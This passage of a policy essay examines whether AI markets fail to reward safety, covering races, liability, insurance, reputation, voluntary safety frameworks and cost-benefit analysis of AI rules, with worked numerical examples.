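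Bengio and colleagues say that competition may discourage AI companies from testing thoroughly, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over the long term. Comparing the tests a developer planned with the tests it completed would give better evidence of whether competition reduces testing. If developers regularly cut tests short when a rival was about to release a model, and their own staff thought the remaining tests worthwhile, the evidence of a harmful race would be strong.

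In a 2026 revision of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues note that Anthropic restricted its release of Claude Mythos that April under a programme called Project Glasswing, which was meant to reveal risks before a wider release. This counts against the claim that competition always makes developers rush. But a company with a clear lead gives up less by waiting, so its behaviour when rivals are close behind would be more informative.

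A fast release can also be the right decision, because delay leaves customers without a useful product and at some point more testing reveals little. Competition can even improve safety as a side effect. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that developers competing to sell better coding assistants may make their models easier to control.

### Firms that could not pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose the law made a developer fully liable for the $10 billion harm in the earlier example, but the developer had only $2 billion. It could pay at most 20% of the harm, so it would still decline the test. The problem is worst for the largest harms. If the potential harm were $100 billion, society would gain $1 billion from the test, but the developer would still gain no more than $20 million because it could not lose more than its $2 billion.

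The obvious sign is a developer whose assets and insurance are small compared with the harm its product could plausibly do. A company that moves its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money would be a more worrying sign. Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, which would leave more firms underinsured.

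The exclusions do not prove that the firms are careless or unable to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues interpret them as a sign of uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Insurers might also want to sell AI cover separately at a higher price. Some leading developers are also very large, and Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, mention company valuations above half a trillion dollars. A valuation is not cash, and a disaster could destroy much of it. Still, these valuations suggest that, except for truly catastrophic harms, the diagnosis fits start-ups and small distributors of open models better than the largest companies.

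### Market power

A firm with few competitors can raise its prices or let quality slip, including safety. Goldstein and Salib describe two ways to look for this power. The direct way is to examine the market as it is, for instance by checking whether prices rose after a merger or whether customers find it hard to switch. The other is to ask whether the industry's structure favours a single firm.

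Some features of the AI market could lead to monopoly. Training a leading model is very expensive, but answering one more question costs little, so one company might serve the market more cheaply than two. Users may also supply data that improves the model, which attracts more users. But Goldstein and Salib argue that other companies can match a leading model about six months later for a fraction of the cost, and that user data has become less important because developers now improve models largely by having them practise on hard problems in virtual environments.

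The test results described earlier mostly support the claim about fast followers. Open models were only months behind on cyber tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost far less to run than Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also less capable, so the prices are not directly comparable. Customers who can accept a weaker model have a cheap alternative, but there is much less choice for those who need the best one.

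High prices for the newest models are therefore ambiguous evidence of a market failure. Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be desirable because it rewards innovation, as a patent does. This explanation would be much less convincing if prices stayed high after competitors caught up, or if the leading companies made it hard for customers to leave.

More competition could also make a race worse. Bryan and Teodoridis discuss a theory in which some firms want to sell a safer product that performs slightly worse. Strong competition makes that product harder to sell, but it also lowers profits across the market, so a firm gives up less profit by selling the safer product. The net effect is unclear. Officials who find both market power and a race should not assume that correcting one will help with the other.

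### What researchers have derived and what they have measured

Most recent work on AI market failures infers likely problems from incentives and measures little. Bengio and colleagues draw on existing research to identify three difficulties that they class as market failures: many harms fall on third parties, competition may reward speed over safety, and it is unclear whether liability law suits general-purpose AI. Their wording is cautious; for example, they say companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harm. They do not estimate how much companies underspend on reducing harm, so their account is a good guide to where to look, but officials would still have to measure the size of each failure.

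Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a much bolder claim and derive it from a mathematical model. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents take over a task once automating it costs less than the human wage.
2. People check the result only if checking costs less than the budget for it.
3. More computing power makes automation cheaper, but checking depends on human experience and on how long it takes for mistakes to show.
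4. Agents therefore take over a growing set of tasks that nobody can afford to check.
5. Firms deploy the agents anyway, because they collect the gains while much of the risk falls on others.

Catalini and colleagues call the result the "Trojan Horse" externality and give its size as

X = (1 − a) × (1 − v) × L,

where a is how well the agents' work matches what people want, v is the share of the work that people can reliably verify, and L is the amount of work the agents do. With 1,000 hours of work, a at 80% and v at 50%, X is 100 hours.

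This result is derived from assumptions. One is that people lose the experience they need for checking as agents take over routine work. Another is that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because the two systems tend to miss the same errors. Both are plausible, but someone would have to measure them. The formula also isn't enough to diagnose a market failure, because it has no term for who bears the loss. If a company's agents write useless reports for its own managers, the company bears the loss and has a strong reason to stop. X is better described as a measure of bad work that nobody caught, only some of which harms outsiders.

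Faivre and Cen take a third approach, listing eight harms that might be externalities: demand for electricity and water, replacement of workers, environmental damage, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk. For each, they explain why the harm may fall on others and why it is hard to measure. The harm from cyberattacks, for example, is hard to measure because nobody knows in advance which capabilities criminals will use. They include some figures, mainly for electricity, but they classify most of the harms by argument. They also have a reason to define externalities broadly, because they are looking for things a government might tax.

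None of these three accounts estimates s, the share of harm that developers bear. An evaluator could estimate it roughly from good incident records. If 50 incidents cost their victims $200 million and cost the developers $20 million in compensation, refunds and lost sales, the average share would be 10%. The share would probably be lower for a disaster, since the developer might not be able to pay. A more informative study would look at what happens when the share changes, for example by comparing developers' testing before and after a court ruling that made them liable.

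Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) write in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* that the US government generally does the necessary legal and economic analysis before it blocks a merger, but that much of this work remains undone for rules meant to correct market failures in cybersecurity. Much of it also seems to remain undone for AI.

### Two contrasting cases

Some people use AI to make intimate images of others without their consent. Bengio and colleagues call this a "typical market failure", because the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the product's development cost.

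The care formula shows why the developer of a general image model might do too little to prevent harm. Suppose a better filter would cost $1 million a year and prevent $10 million of harm. If the developer bears 2% of the harm, the filter saves it only $200,000, so the developer has no financial reason to install it. The victim was never a customer, so she cannot influence this decision by refusing to buy, and the buyer is already getting what he wants.

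Officials would still have to consider an innocent explanation. Even a good filter will miss some requests, and blocking those too might require the developer to refuse a great many harmless pictures. An app whose purpose is to make such images does not have that defence. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited, which makes the size of the failure harder to estimate, but the mechanism is clear.

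A government can also prohibit the images because they violate the victims' rights, whether or not it has diagnosed a market failure. A strict economic calculation would count the customers' enjoyment as a benefit, and most people would rightly object to that.

Tsoy uses the example of a travel agency that pays for an AI chatbot to answer its customers' questions. The chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. The harm might be expensive, but it falls mainly on the business that chose and paid for the product. The agency can ask for a discount, train the chatbot further or buy a different one. If many of the developer's customers do the same, the developer loses money and has a reason to improve the product.

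In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads businesses like the agency to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. The developer's customers will pay more for a safer model, so it also has an incentive to invest in safety, though a weaker one. There may be some underinvestment, but far less than in the first case.

The diagnosis would change with the facts. If the agency could not have discovered the fault before signing a long contract, the problem might be an information asymmetry. If no other supplier would take its business, the problem might be market power. If an employer bought a similar tool to screen job applicants, good candidates might be turned down because of errors the employer never noticed. The employer would bear part of that loss, but the rejected applicants, who had no say in the purchase, would bear the rest.

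### Whether almost anything counts

Critics complain that the concept is too broad to be useful, and the list by Faivre and Cen gives that complaint some support. They treat false answers from chatbots as an externality because users have to check them, although many of those users are customers who could go elsewhere. Under catastrophic risk, they also count the cost of public fear, even if the catastrophe never happens. But they say that replacing workers is not an externality in itself, and look instead at the wider effects, such as lower tax revenue.

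In a commentary, FEE, a free-market education foundation, asks what market failure requires immediate regulation of AI. This is a fair question, and officials should be able to answer it before they write a rule. Econlib (2013), an economics site, argues that the lack of a known cheap solution to a problem is not a market failure, and that economists who claim one usually try to show an externality or a public good. Much of the difficulty of making AI reliable may come from the lack of a cheap solution. If no known method would make a model safer at a reasonable cost, the developer's failure to use one is not evidence about its incentives.

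*The Misuse and Abuse of "Market Failure"* raises a deeper objection, that economists compare real markets with an ideal nobody could reach, when imperfections are what prompt entrepreneurs to find improvements. The definition used here avoids the first part of this objection because it requires an achievable alternative. The second part predicts that someone will solve the problem for profit. This may well come true, but without a date or a mechanism the prediction is as hard to disprove as the claim it opposes, since a defender of the market can always say that the solution is on its way.

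Bryan and Teodoridis ask regulators to name the precise failure and explain why market incentives make it worse. Regulators could also say in advance what evidence would prove the diagnosis wrong, which is the best protection against both kinds of vagueness.

| Diagnosis | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Externality | Developers take no more care when they bear much more of the harm, or the extra care costs more than the harm it prevents |
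| Information asymmetry | Buyers who receive reliable safety ratings choose the same products at the same prices |
| Public good | Developers already fund the research, and public money only replaces theirs |
| Race | Developers test as thoroughly with a rival close behind as they do with a clear lead |
| Judgment-proof firms | Firms with few assets take as much care as similar firms with many |
| Market power | Customers switch easily, and prices fall once followers catch up |

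None of these findings would be conclusive, because firms differ in many ways. For instance, small firms might take as much care as large ones because their investors insist on it, and the investors might later change their minds. But several of the comparisons use evidence available before any disaster, such as how long developers test and how much they spend on safeguards. Such evidence matters most for catastrophic harms, because officials cannot wait for those harms to happen before measuring them.

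## Checking whether firms, courts and insurers already correct the problem

Once officials have identified why a developer might take too little care, they have to ask what would happen without a new rule, because customers, courts or insurers may already be correcting the problem. Existing law on contracts, consumer protection and negligence would still apply, and some of the private pressure on developers depends on it.

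Officials should also compare a rule with what developers are likely to be doing without it by the time it takes effect. Suppose developers with 60% of the market have adopted a precaution, and that share looks likely to reach 85% in two years without a rule. A rule that takes two years to come into force could then add at most 15 percentage points, rather than the 40 it could add if it applied today.

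### Customers who pay for safety

Tsoy's model, the source of the travel agency example, shows how customers can push a developer towards safety even if nobody ever sues it. One AI provider serves several competing businesses, and events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
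4. The businesses compete for customers.

Accidents cost the businesses money, through lost reputation or penalties. Tsoy writes a business's cost per unit of output as

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the penalty for imperfect training. The provider's safety data is n and the business's own is k. The exponent ρ is below one because general data suits a particular business less well than its own data does, and β sets how quickly errors fall as data grows.

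A safer model saves the businesses money, so they will pay more for it. If extra training would save them $10 million in total, and the provider could capture 40% of that through higher fees, it would spend up to $4 million on the training. It would turn down a $6 million programme, even though the savings would exceed the cost. The businesses would gain by paying for the programme together, but each one bargains separately.

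Competition generally leads businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Part of its gain is their loss, so the industry as a whole gains less than the business does. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five businesses selling moderately similar products, a cost saving is worth about 2.3 times as much to the business that makes it as to the industry.

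Industry profit is an undemanding standard, though. If the calculation includes what consumers gain from cheaper products, the same five businesses have slightly too little incentive to invest. Neither calculation includes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy adds only in an appendix. Adding competitors can also lead each business to do less safety training, because it sells less and so gains less from the training.

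The model leaves out catastrophic risk, and increasing b would not fix this. Tsoy assumes that errors fall smoothly with more training data, that the business using the AI pays for them, and that these costs are small compared with its margins. All three assumptions could fail if a model helped someone attack a power grid. Nobody has a reliable curve relating such events to training data, the provider's customers might lose nothing, and the damage could exceed the value of every company in the supply chain. The model is still a reason to leave many ordinary errors in business products to the market.

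Some buyers already choose cheaper models where the stakes are low. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) mentions that DoorDash, the delivery company, uses one of Moonshot's open-weight models for "lower-level work". This is compatible with healthy demand for safety, since a careful buyer would spend less on safety for minor tasks. But in Tsoy's model, businesses that switch to an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training overall, because no provider has a reason to keep adding more.

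An evaluator could check whether customer demand corrects the problem by asking large buyers for records of recent purchases. If buyers requested safety results, and firms with better results won contracts or higher fees, demand is probably correcting the faults that buyers can see. The records would reveal little about harm to people other than the buyers.

### Reputation

Reputation can protect people who aren't part of a sale, because customers may leave a company that hurts strangers. This works only if the harm becomes public and people know which company caused it.

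Customers can judge the reputation of a firm or an industry more easily than the quality of a particular product, as Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of how insurers affect safety. When firms share a reputation, a careless firm benefits from the care its rivals take, and one firm's disaster damages them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators realised that they shared a reputation and founded a body to inspect one another's plants. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

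The nuclear case is an awkward precedent for opponents of licensing, because the operators organised only after the accident and under a federal regulator that could revoke their licences. Trout reports that the inspection body once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to that regulator. AI developers have their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is very far from being able to play a similar role.

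An evaluator could test whether reputational damage penalises careless developers by comparing sales before and after a well-publicised incident. If only the responsible developer loses customers, the penalty falls on the right firm, but if every developer loses them, careful firms are losing business because of a careless one. The UK AISI incident in July 2026 might be a suitable case because the investigators published results for each model, although new releases around the same time would make the sales figures harder to interpret.

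### Voluntary standards and promises

Developers have also written their own standards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, for instance by adding safeguards once a model passes a danger threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies may change as developers learn more. This flexibility is sensible for a new technology, but it also lets a company weaken a commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.

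Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise only if the promise is precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field. The more serious finding is that many commitments are too vague to tell whether the company kept them.

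Some companies have weakened fairly clear promises. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, asks experts to grade developers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

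The grades are informed opinion, not an audit. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' own survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. The finding about pauses deserves more weight than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy.

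The Midas Project, which tracks changes to company policies, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It found that companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. It lists OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 under the heading "Evading the rules". Because the group looks for violations, its cases can't be used to estimate how often companies keep their commitments.

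The Longterm Wiki reproduces scores for 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House. On average, they scored 71% for sharing safety research, 62% for red teaming (attacking their own models to find faults), and only 17% for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero for protecting weights. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, so the low score may partly reflect a lack of disclosure rather than poor security. But the scores are also roughly what one would expect if companies preferred commitments that benefit them, since sharing research earns public credit, while good security is expensive and mostly invisible.

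An evaluator with access to internal records could improve on all of these reviews by listing each promise precise enough to test and checking what the company did the first time that keeping it would have delayed a release. This check is needed because promises are little evidence of restraint if keeping them has never required the company to give anything up.

### Two cases of restraint

Two developers accepted a cost in 2026. In April, one of them, Anthropic, kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model, the first time it had done so without a commercial release. Only selected organisations got access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that priority went to companies critical to the internet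 and maintainers of open-source software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The restriction has partly lasted. Anthropic still limits its Mythos models to vetted organisations, but it sells similar capabilities to the public as Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the latest Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The protection therefore depends on how well Fable's safeguards work.

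The other case is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. According to The Next Web, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This made the model somewhat worse at hacking, though still far better at it than its predecessor. Even so, the company had changed its approach, since three months earlier the safeguards on Kimi K3 had not blocked attack development at all, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

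Removing training material also suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse, because users can strip out refusals fairly easily. They could still try to restore the missing skills with further training, and nobody can recall the weights, which have been public since November.

### Whether one developer's restraint is undone by another

Whether firms, courts and insurers already correct the problem depends on how the harm arises. A developer that improves its chatbot's advice protects its own users, whatever its rivals do. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model without effective safeguards. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of withholding a dangerous capability, the chance that all five withhold it is 59%. With ten developers, the chance falls to 35%.

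The events of 2026 fit this pattern, with some delay. Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in April. Kimi K3, which anyone could download, had done the same by late July, but it was much weaker at developing attacks. Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders at least three months before the simpler kind of attack became widely available, and longer for the harder kind.

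That time was valuable, given the thousands of vulnerabilities that early users of Mythos Preview found. But the leading developer's restraint here provides only a delay, so an evaluator should measure how long it lasts and how many of the vulnerabilities people fix during it. If fixes usually take longer than the delay, the problem remains uncorrected despite the developer's restraint.

### Existing law and lawsuits

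Courts can already make companies pay for harm that AI causes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The airline bore the cost, not the developer of the underlying technology, as in Tsoy's model. That liability gives an airline a reason to demand a better chatbot.

Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the businesses to the provider would change only the fee, because the provider would charge more to cover it. That result depends on everyone in the chain being able to pay and bargain, and on someone in the chain already bearing the loss. If the loss currently falls on people outside the chain, making any company in the chain liable could change how much care it takes.

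The research that Trout reviews suggests that liability matters much more for product safety when the victims are strangers than when they are customers. Customers already press for safer products, so more liability for harm to them sometimes has little or no effect. Customer pressure and liability are both weak when the harm to strangers is spread thinly over many people, when nobody can trace it to a developer, or when it exceeds what the developer could pay.

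The threat of a lawsuit can also encourage a company to make harm harder to prove instead of preventing it, since either would reduce its liability and making harm harder to prove may be cheaper. For example, the company might have lawyers keep damaging findings confidential.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how well the courts are working, since few lawsuits could mean that there is little harm or that victims cannot sue. An evaluator could instead follow a sample of serious incidents and record whether the victim learned that an AI system was involved, whether anyone brought a claim, how much of the loss the victim recovered, and whether the developer changed the product. Some answers will take years. Plaintiffs are already suing developers over chatbots that allegedly contributed to self-harm, but until courts decide more of these cases, officials can only guess how far existing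 law reaches.

### Insurance

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can offset this by charging careless clients more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm overall.

An insurer can improve a company's decisions only if something is already distorting them and the insurer has the means and the motive to correct the distortion. Trout applies this reasoning to four kinds of accident, classified by whether the victims are customers or strangers and whether the accidents are small and frequent or rare and catastrophic.

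Trout finds little sign of market distortion for small, frequent accidents. Companies learn from repeated errors, and reliable products sell better. Brokers generally expect existing business policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false answers and copyright claims. Several insurers have also begun to sell dedicated AI cover. This could change quickly if many more insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies.

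Firms and insurers are less likely to correct for rare catastrophes, especially those that hurt strangers. Trout's reasons include a race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, a shared reputation and overconfident founders. A precaution against an event that may never happen wins few customers, and a start-up may worry more about falling behind than about a disaster. Existing insurance policies mostly don't cover such events, because they limit each claim and exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. According to Trout, the economy is largely uninsured against them.

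Insurers could do little about a very large developer's inability to pay. Trout estimates that commercial cover for one company tops out at about $20 billion. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and could halve that chance:

| Developer's own assets | Yearly gain from halving the risk, uninsured | Yearly premium saving with $20 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|
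| $5 billion | $25 million | $100 million |
| $300 billion | $500 million | $100 million |

The small developer can lose only $5 billion, so accurately priced insurance would make the precaution far more attractive to it. The large developer can pay for the whole harm and already has $500 million at stake each year. Insurance would turn $100 million of that into a lower premium without adding to the total. If the insurer failed to notice the precaution, the large developer would have less reason to take it than it would without insurance.

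The table covers only the inability to pay. An insurer might still help a large developer by inspecting its work or funding research that all its clients could use. But insurers can miss dangers. The operators of Three Mile Island, for example, had liability insurance at the time of the accident.

Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, though the company did not fund the research, and the paper favours a larger role for insurers. The finding about large developers is more credible because it counts against a standard argument for insurance and contradicts Trout's earlier work. The 2025 estimates of company finances are now too low for the leading start-ups, which strengthens the point about size because more developers now resemble the second row of the table.

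Officials can check insurance more directly than reputation. They can ask to see the policies, read the limits and exclusions, and find out whether the insurer inspected anything and whether the premium fell after the developer improved its safeguards. If careful and careless developers pay the same price for the same cover, insurance is spreading the losses without reducing them.

### Why private oversight depends on public law

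These private forces cannot fully replace government, because several of them rely on it. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that companies have the technical knowledge that government lacks, but only government can set a minimum standard that binds everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and license the private bodies that check on developers. They add that a standard-setting body represents only its members, whereas how much risk a society should accept must be decided publicly.

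Their historical examples support part of this. American railways standardised time zones and track gauges largely on their own. But a federal agency oversees the private organisation that regulates stockbrokers, and privately written fire codes are binding because public officials adopt them. The kind of problem may explain the difference. A railway gains by using the same gauge as its neighbours, so nobody has to enforce the agreement, while an AI developer can gain by skipping a safety test that its rivals complete.

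Hadfield and Freedman also argue that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability rules. This seems too strong for small losses, which insurers already cover, but much more convincing for catastrophes, where insurers have no history of claims and no settled view of who would have to pay. Similarly, a failed audit matters little unless a customer, a court or an insurer acts on it.

Freedman runs an organisation that promotes licensed private verifiers, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But his argument exposes a weakness in the case for relying on private correction, because opponents of licensing cannot count on courts and insurers while also opposing the liability rules that those institutions need. An evaluator should therefore ask whether private correction is weak because the market has failed or because the law it depends on is unclear. If the law is unclear, clarifying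 it may be enough.

### A test for an uncorrected problem

An official could call a problem uncorrected if the answer to the first question below is yes and no private force passes all of the next four:

1. **Shortfall:** Is there a specific precaution that is worth its cost and that developers responsible for much of the risk have not adopted?
2. **Motive:** Does someone with power over those developers, such as a customer, a court or an insurer, stand to gain if they adopt it?
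3. **Knowledge:** Can that person or body tell which developers have taken the precaution?
4. **Reach:** Will the pressure affect enough developers to reduce the harm, including those that make no promises?
5. **Timing:** Will it work before the harm becomes severe, and before a new rule could take effect?

The official should cite conduct as evidence for each answer, such as a changed product or a lost contract, and set a date for checking it again. Several forces may work together, so if none passes alone, the official should check whether a combination does. If the evidence is missing, the official should record the answer as "unknown" and not treat that as proof either way.

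Bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot would probably count as corrected, because the agency loses money and can compare products and switch within months. For claims that chatbots contributed to self-harm, the answer is unknown because the courts have not yet shown how they will treat them. Hacking ability in open-weight models looks uncorrected. Moonshot's filtering shows that a precaution exists, but it removed only part of the danger. The victims are mostly third parties, and a single developer that doesn't take the precaution can supply every attacker.

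## Estimating the benefits and costs of a rule

An uncorrected problem justifies a rule only if the rule would do more good than harm. To estimate this, officials compare the future with the rule to the future without it, which is called the baseline. A mistake about the baseline distorts every later figure.

### The baseline and the guidance in force

A US rule counts as economically significant if it will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, according to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Executive Order 12866 requires a full analysis of the benefits and costs of such a rule. OIRA's parent, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), first issued instructions for that analysis, called Circular A-4, in 2003. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, but OMB rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text,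 according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

The baseline in Circular A-4 is the agency's best assessment of how the world would develop without the rule, which may differ a lot from the world today. The agency then estimates what would change under the rule and under the main alternatives. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) includes not regulating as one of those alternatives.

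British officials use the Treasury's *Green Book* (2026), which calls the baseline "business as usual". This baseline includes whatever people, firms and public bodies would do on their own. Outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as precautions that developers were already going to adopt, are "deadweight", and only the rest are "additional".

Both countries discount future effects, so a harm counts for less the later it comes. The British rate was 3.5% a year in February 2026, with a lower rate of 1.5% for effects on life and health. Freeman and Groom (2026) have since reviewed it for the Treasury in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. Under the 2003 circular, American agencies show results at both 3% and 7%. A $50 billion harm ten years away counts as about $35 billion at 3.5% and $25 billion at 7%. Both governments also focus on effects on their own residents, so preventing a cyberattack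 on Kenyan hospitals would add little or nothing to the estimated benefits of a British rule.

American practice has moved away from the written method. *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), by former OIRA analyst Stuart Shapiro, describes an October 2025 memo that cut the review time for deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28. The memo also lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as greater private freedom. An agency could therefore repeal an AI rule with much less analysis than it would need to issue one. Shapiro concedes that earlier presidents also overrode analyses they disliked, but thinks they still felt bound to respect the norm.

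### Why only the added risk counts

A rule about a new model can reduce only the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Suppose the yearly chance of a very destructive cyberattack is 3% without the new model, because attackers have older models and their own skills, and would be 4% if the developer released it. Keeping the model off the market would lower the chance by one percentage point. An official who credited the rule with removing the whole 4% would overstate its benefit fourfold.

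This limits what even a strict rule can achieve. If m is the share of the total risk that comes from the models a rule covers, and k is the share of that risk the rule prevents, the rule cuts the total chance of harm by

e = m × k.

In the example m is 25%, so a perfect rule would cut the chance of an attack by a quarter.

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro in effect argues that m is small for any American licensing rule, because determined criminals could download a similar model from abroad. US developers would still bear the burden of compliance. This is a good argument about capabilities that foreign open-weight models already have, but it is weaker for the newest capabilities, because defenders can fix many flaws in the months before open models catch up.

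If officials compare each model only with the one before it, they can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Ten releases that each add 0.3 percentage points of risk might all look harmless, although together they would add three points. Officials can guard against this by also comparing each model with the tools available at some fixed earlier date.

### What rules cost

Compliance is the easiest cost to estimate, and for reporting duties it seems to be small. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of powerful models report regularly on their work, and estimated the burden at 333 hours. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, published by the free-market think tank AEI, asked three language models for estimates and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. AEI concluded from its comparisons that officials systematically underestimate such costs. These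 three figures are weak evidence for that, since one is below the official number, another is only slightly above it, and none is a measurement. Even 1,140 hours is about seven months' work for one employee, a very small cost for a frontier developer.

The EU's AI Act demands much more of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that published Castro's article, estimated that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, who had worked on the Commission's figures, replied that the think tank had applied their estimate for a firm with no existing safeguards far too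 widely. They expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, and many firms already did some of what the law would require.

CEPS had the stronger argument in that exchange, because costs that firms would have paid anyway should not be attributed to the law, just as benefits that would have occurred anyway should not. But all of these figures are forecasts made before the law passed. They also cover fairly cheap systems for particular uses, so they are a poor guide to frontier models, which need more demanding tests and for which delay matters more.

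Forecasts for Colorado's AI law have similar weaknesses. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute (2025) that the law would reduce employment in the state by 40,000 jobs and output by $7 billion by 2030. The Chamber used the institute's methodology to estimate that similar rules nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs by slowing small businesses' investment in AI. Colorado has less than 2% of the US population, so scaling up the state figure would give a loss of more than two million jobs. The two estimates may cover different effects, but a gap that large suggests the results depend heavily on modelling choices. The institute also says that it mostly left out effects on consumers, so the projection isn't enough to judge whether the law is worth its cost.

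A fuller estimate would also include gains to business. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, a study for the UK government, modelled how regulation might affect customers' trust in AI, and therefore their spending, as well as compliance costs and investment. Compliance may also get cheaper as AI does more of the work. *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes that some rules take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them, which would help small firms in particular. Waiting seems sensible for paperwork requirements, but less so for rules on dangerous capabilities that emerge before compliance can be automated.

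Delaying a model's release can cost far more than complying with a rule. Suppose a new model would be worth $3 billion a year more than the model it replaces, counting the gains to both its users and its developer, and the paperwork costs $1 million. A one-month delay would cost about $250 million. The estimate should count only the improvement over the old model, because customers can keep using the old one in the meantime. Castro warns that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A delay that long would make most AI models pointless to release, but nobody has seriously proposed one, and legislators can set the length of a review.

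The best measurements of the effects of regulatory delay come from drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to new drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. But Carpenter, who later co-wrote the comparison between drug and AI regulation, found with other colleagues that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems.

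These findings show that a slow review can do more harm than the mistakes it prevents, but not that drugs would be better without review, because the FDA still required the same kind of trials when it reviewed drugs faster. The effect is probably a different size for AI. A patient with no good treatment loses more by waiting than a programmer with an older model, but a company can withdraw a bad drug, while nobody can recall a model that has been copied. The finding about deadlines is more useful here, since officials with 30 days to test a model may rush in much the same way.

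Rules can also weaken competition and stop some products from appearing. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared and launches of new apps fell by half, according to Janssen and colleagues (2022). Some of the lost apps may have handled data badly, but we can't assume that all of them did. A similar loss is plausible if an AI law covers thousands of small firms, but much less likely if it covers only a handful of frontier developers. Even then, a high threshold could discourage a smaller firm from growing past it.

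The last large cost is the loss of defensive uses. Early users of Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of security flaws, which would have stayed open for longer if a rule had delayed access to the model. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did, avoids much of this cost. Officials should count the loss of defensive uses only once, either as a cost or as a smaller reduction in risk.

### A break-even calculation

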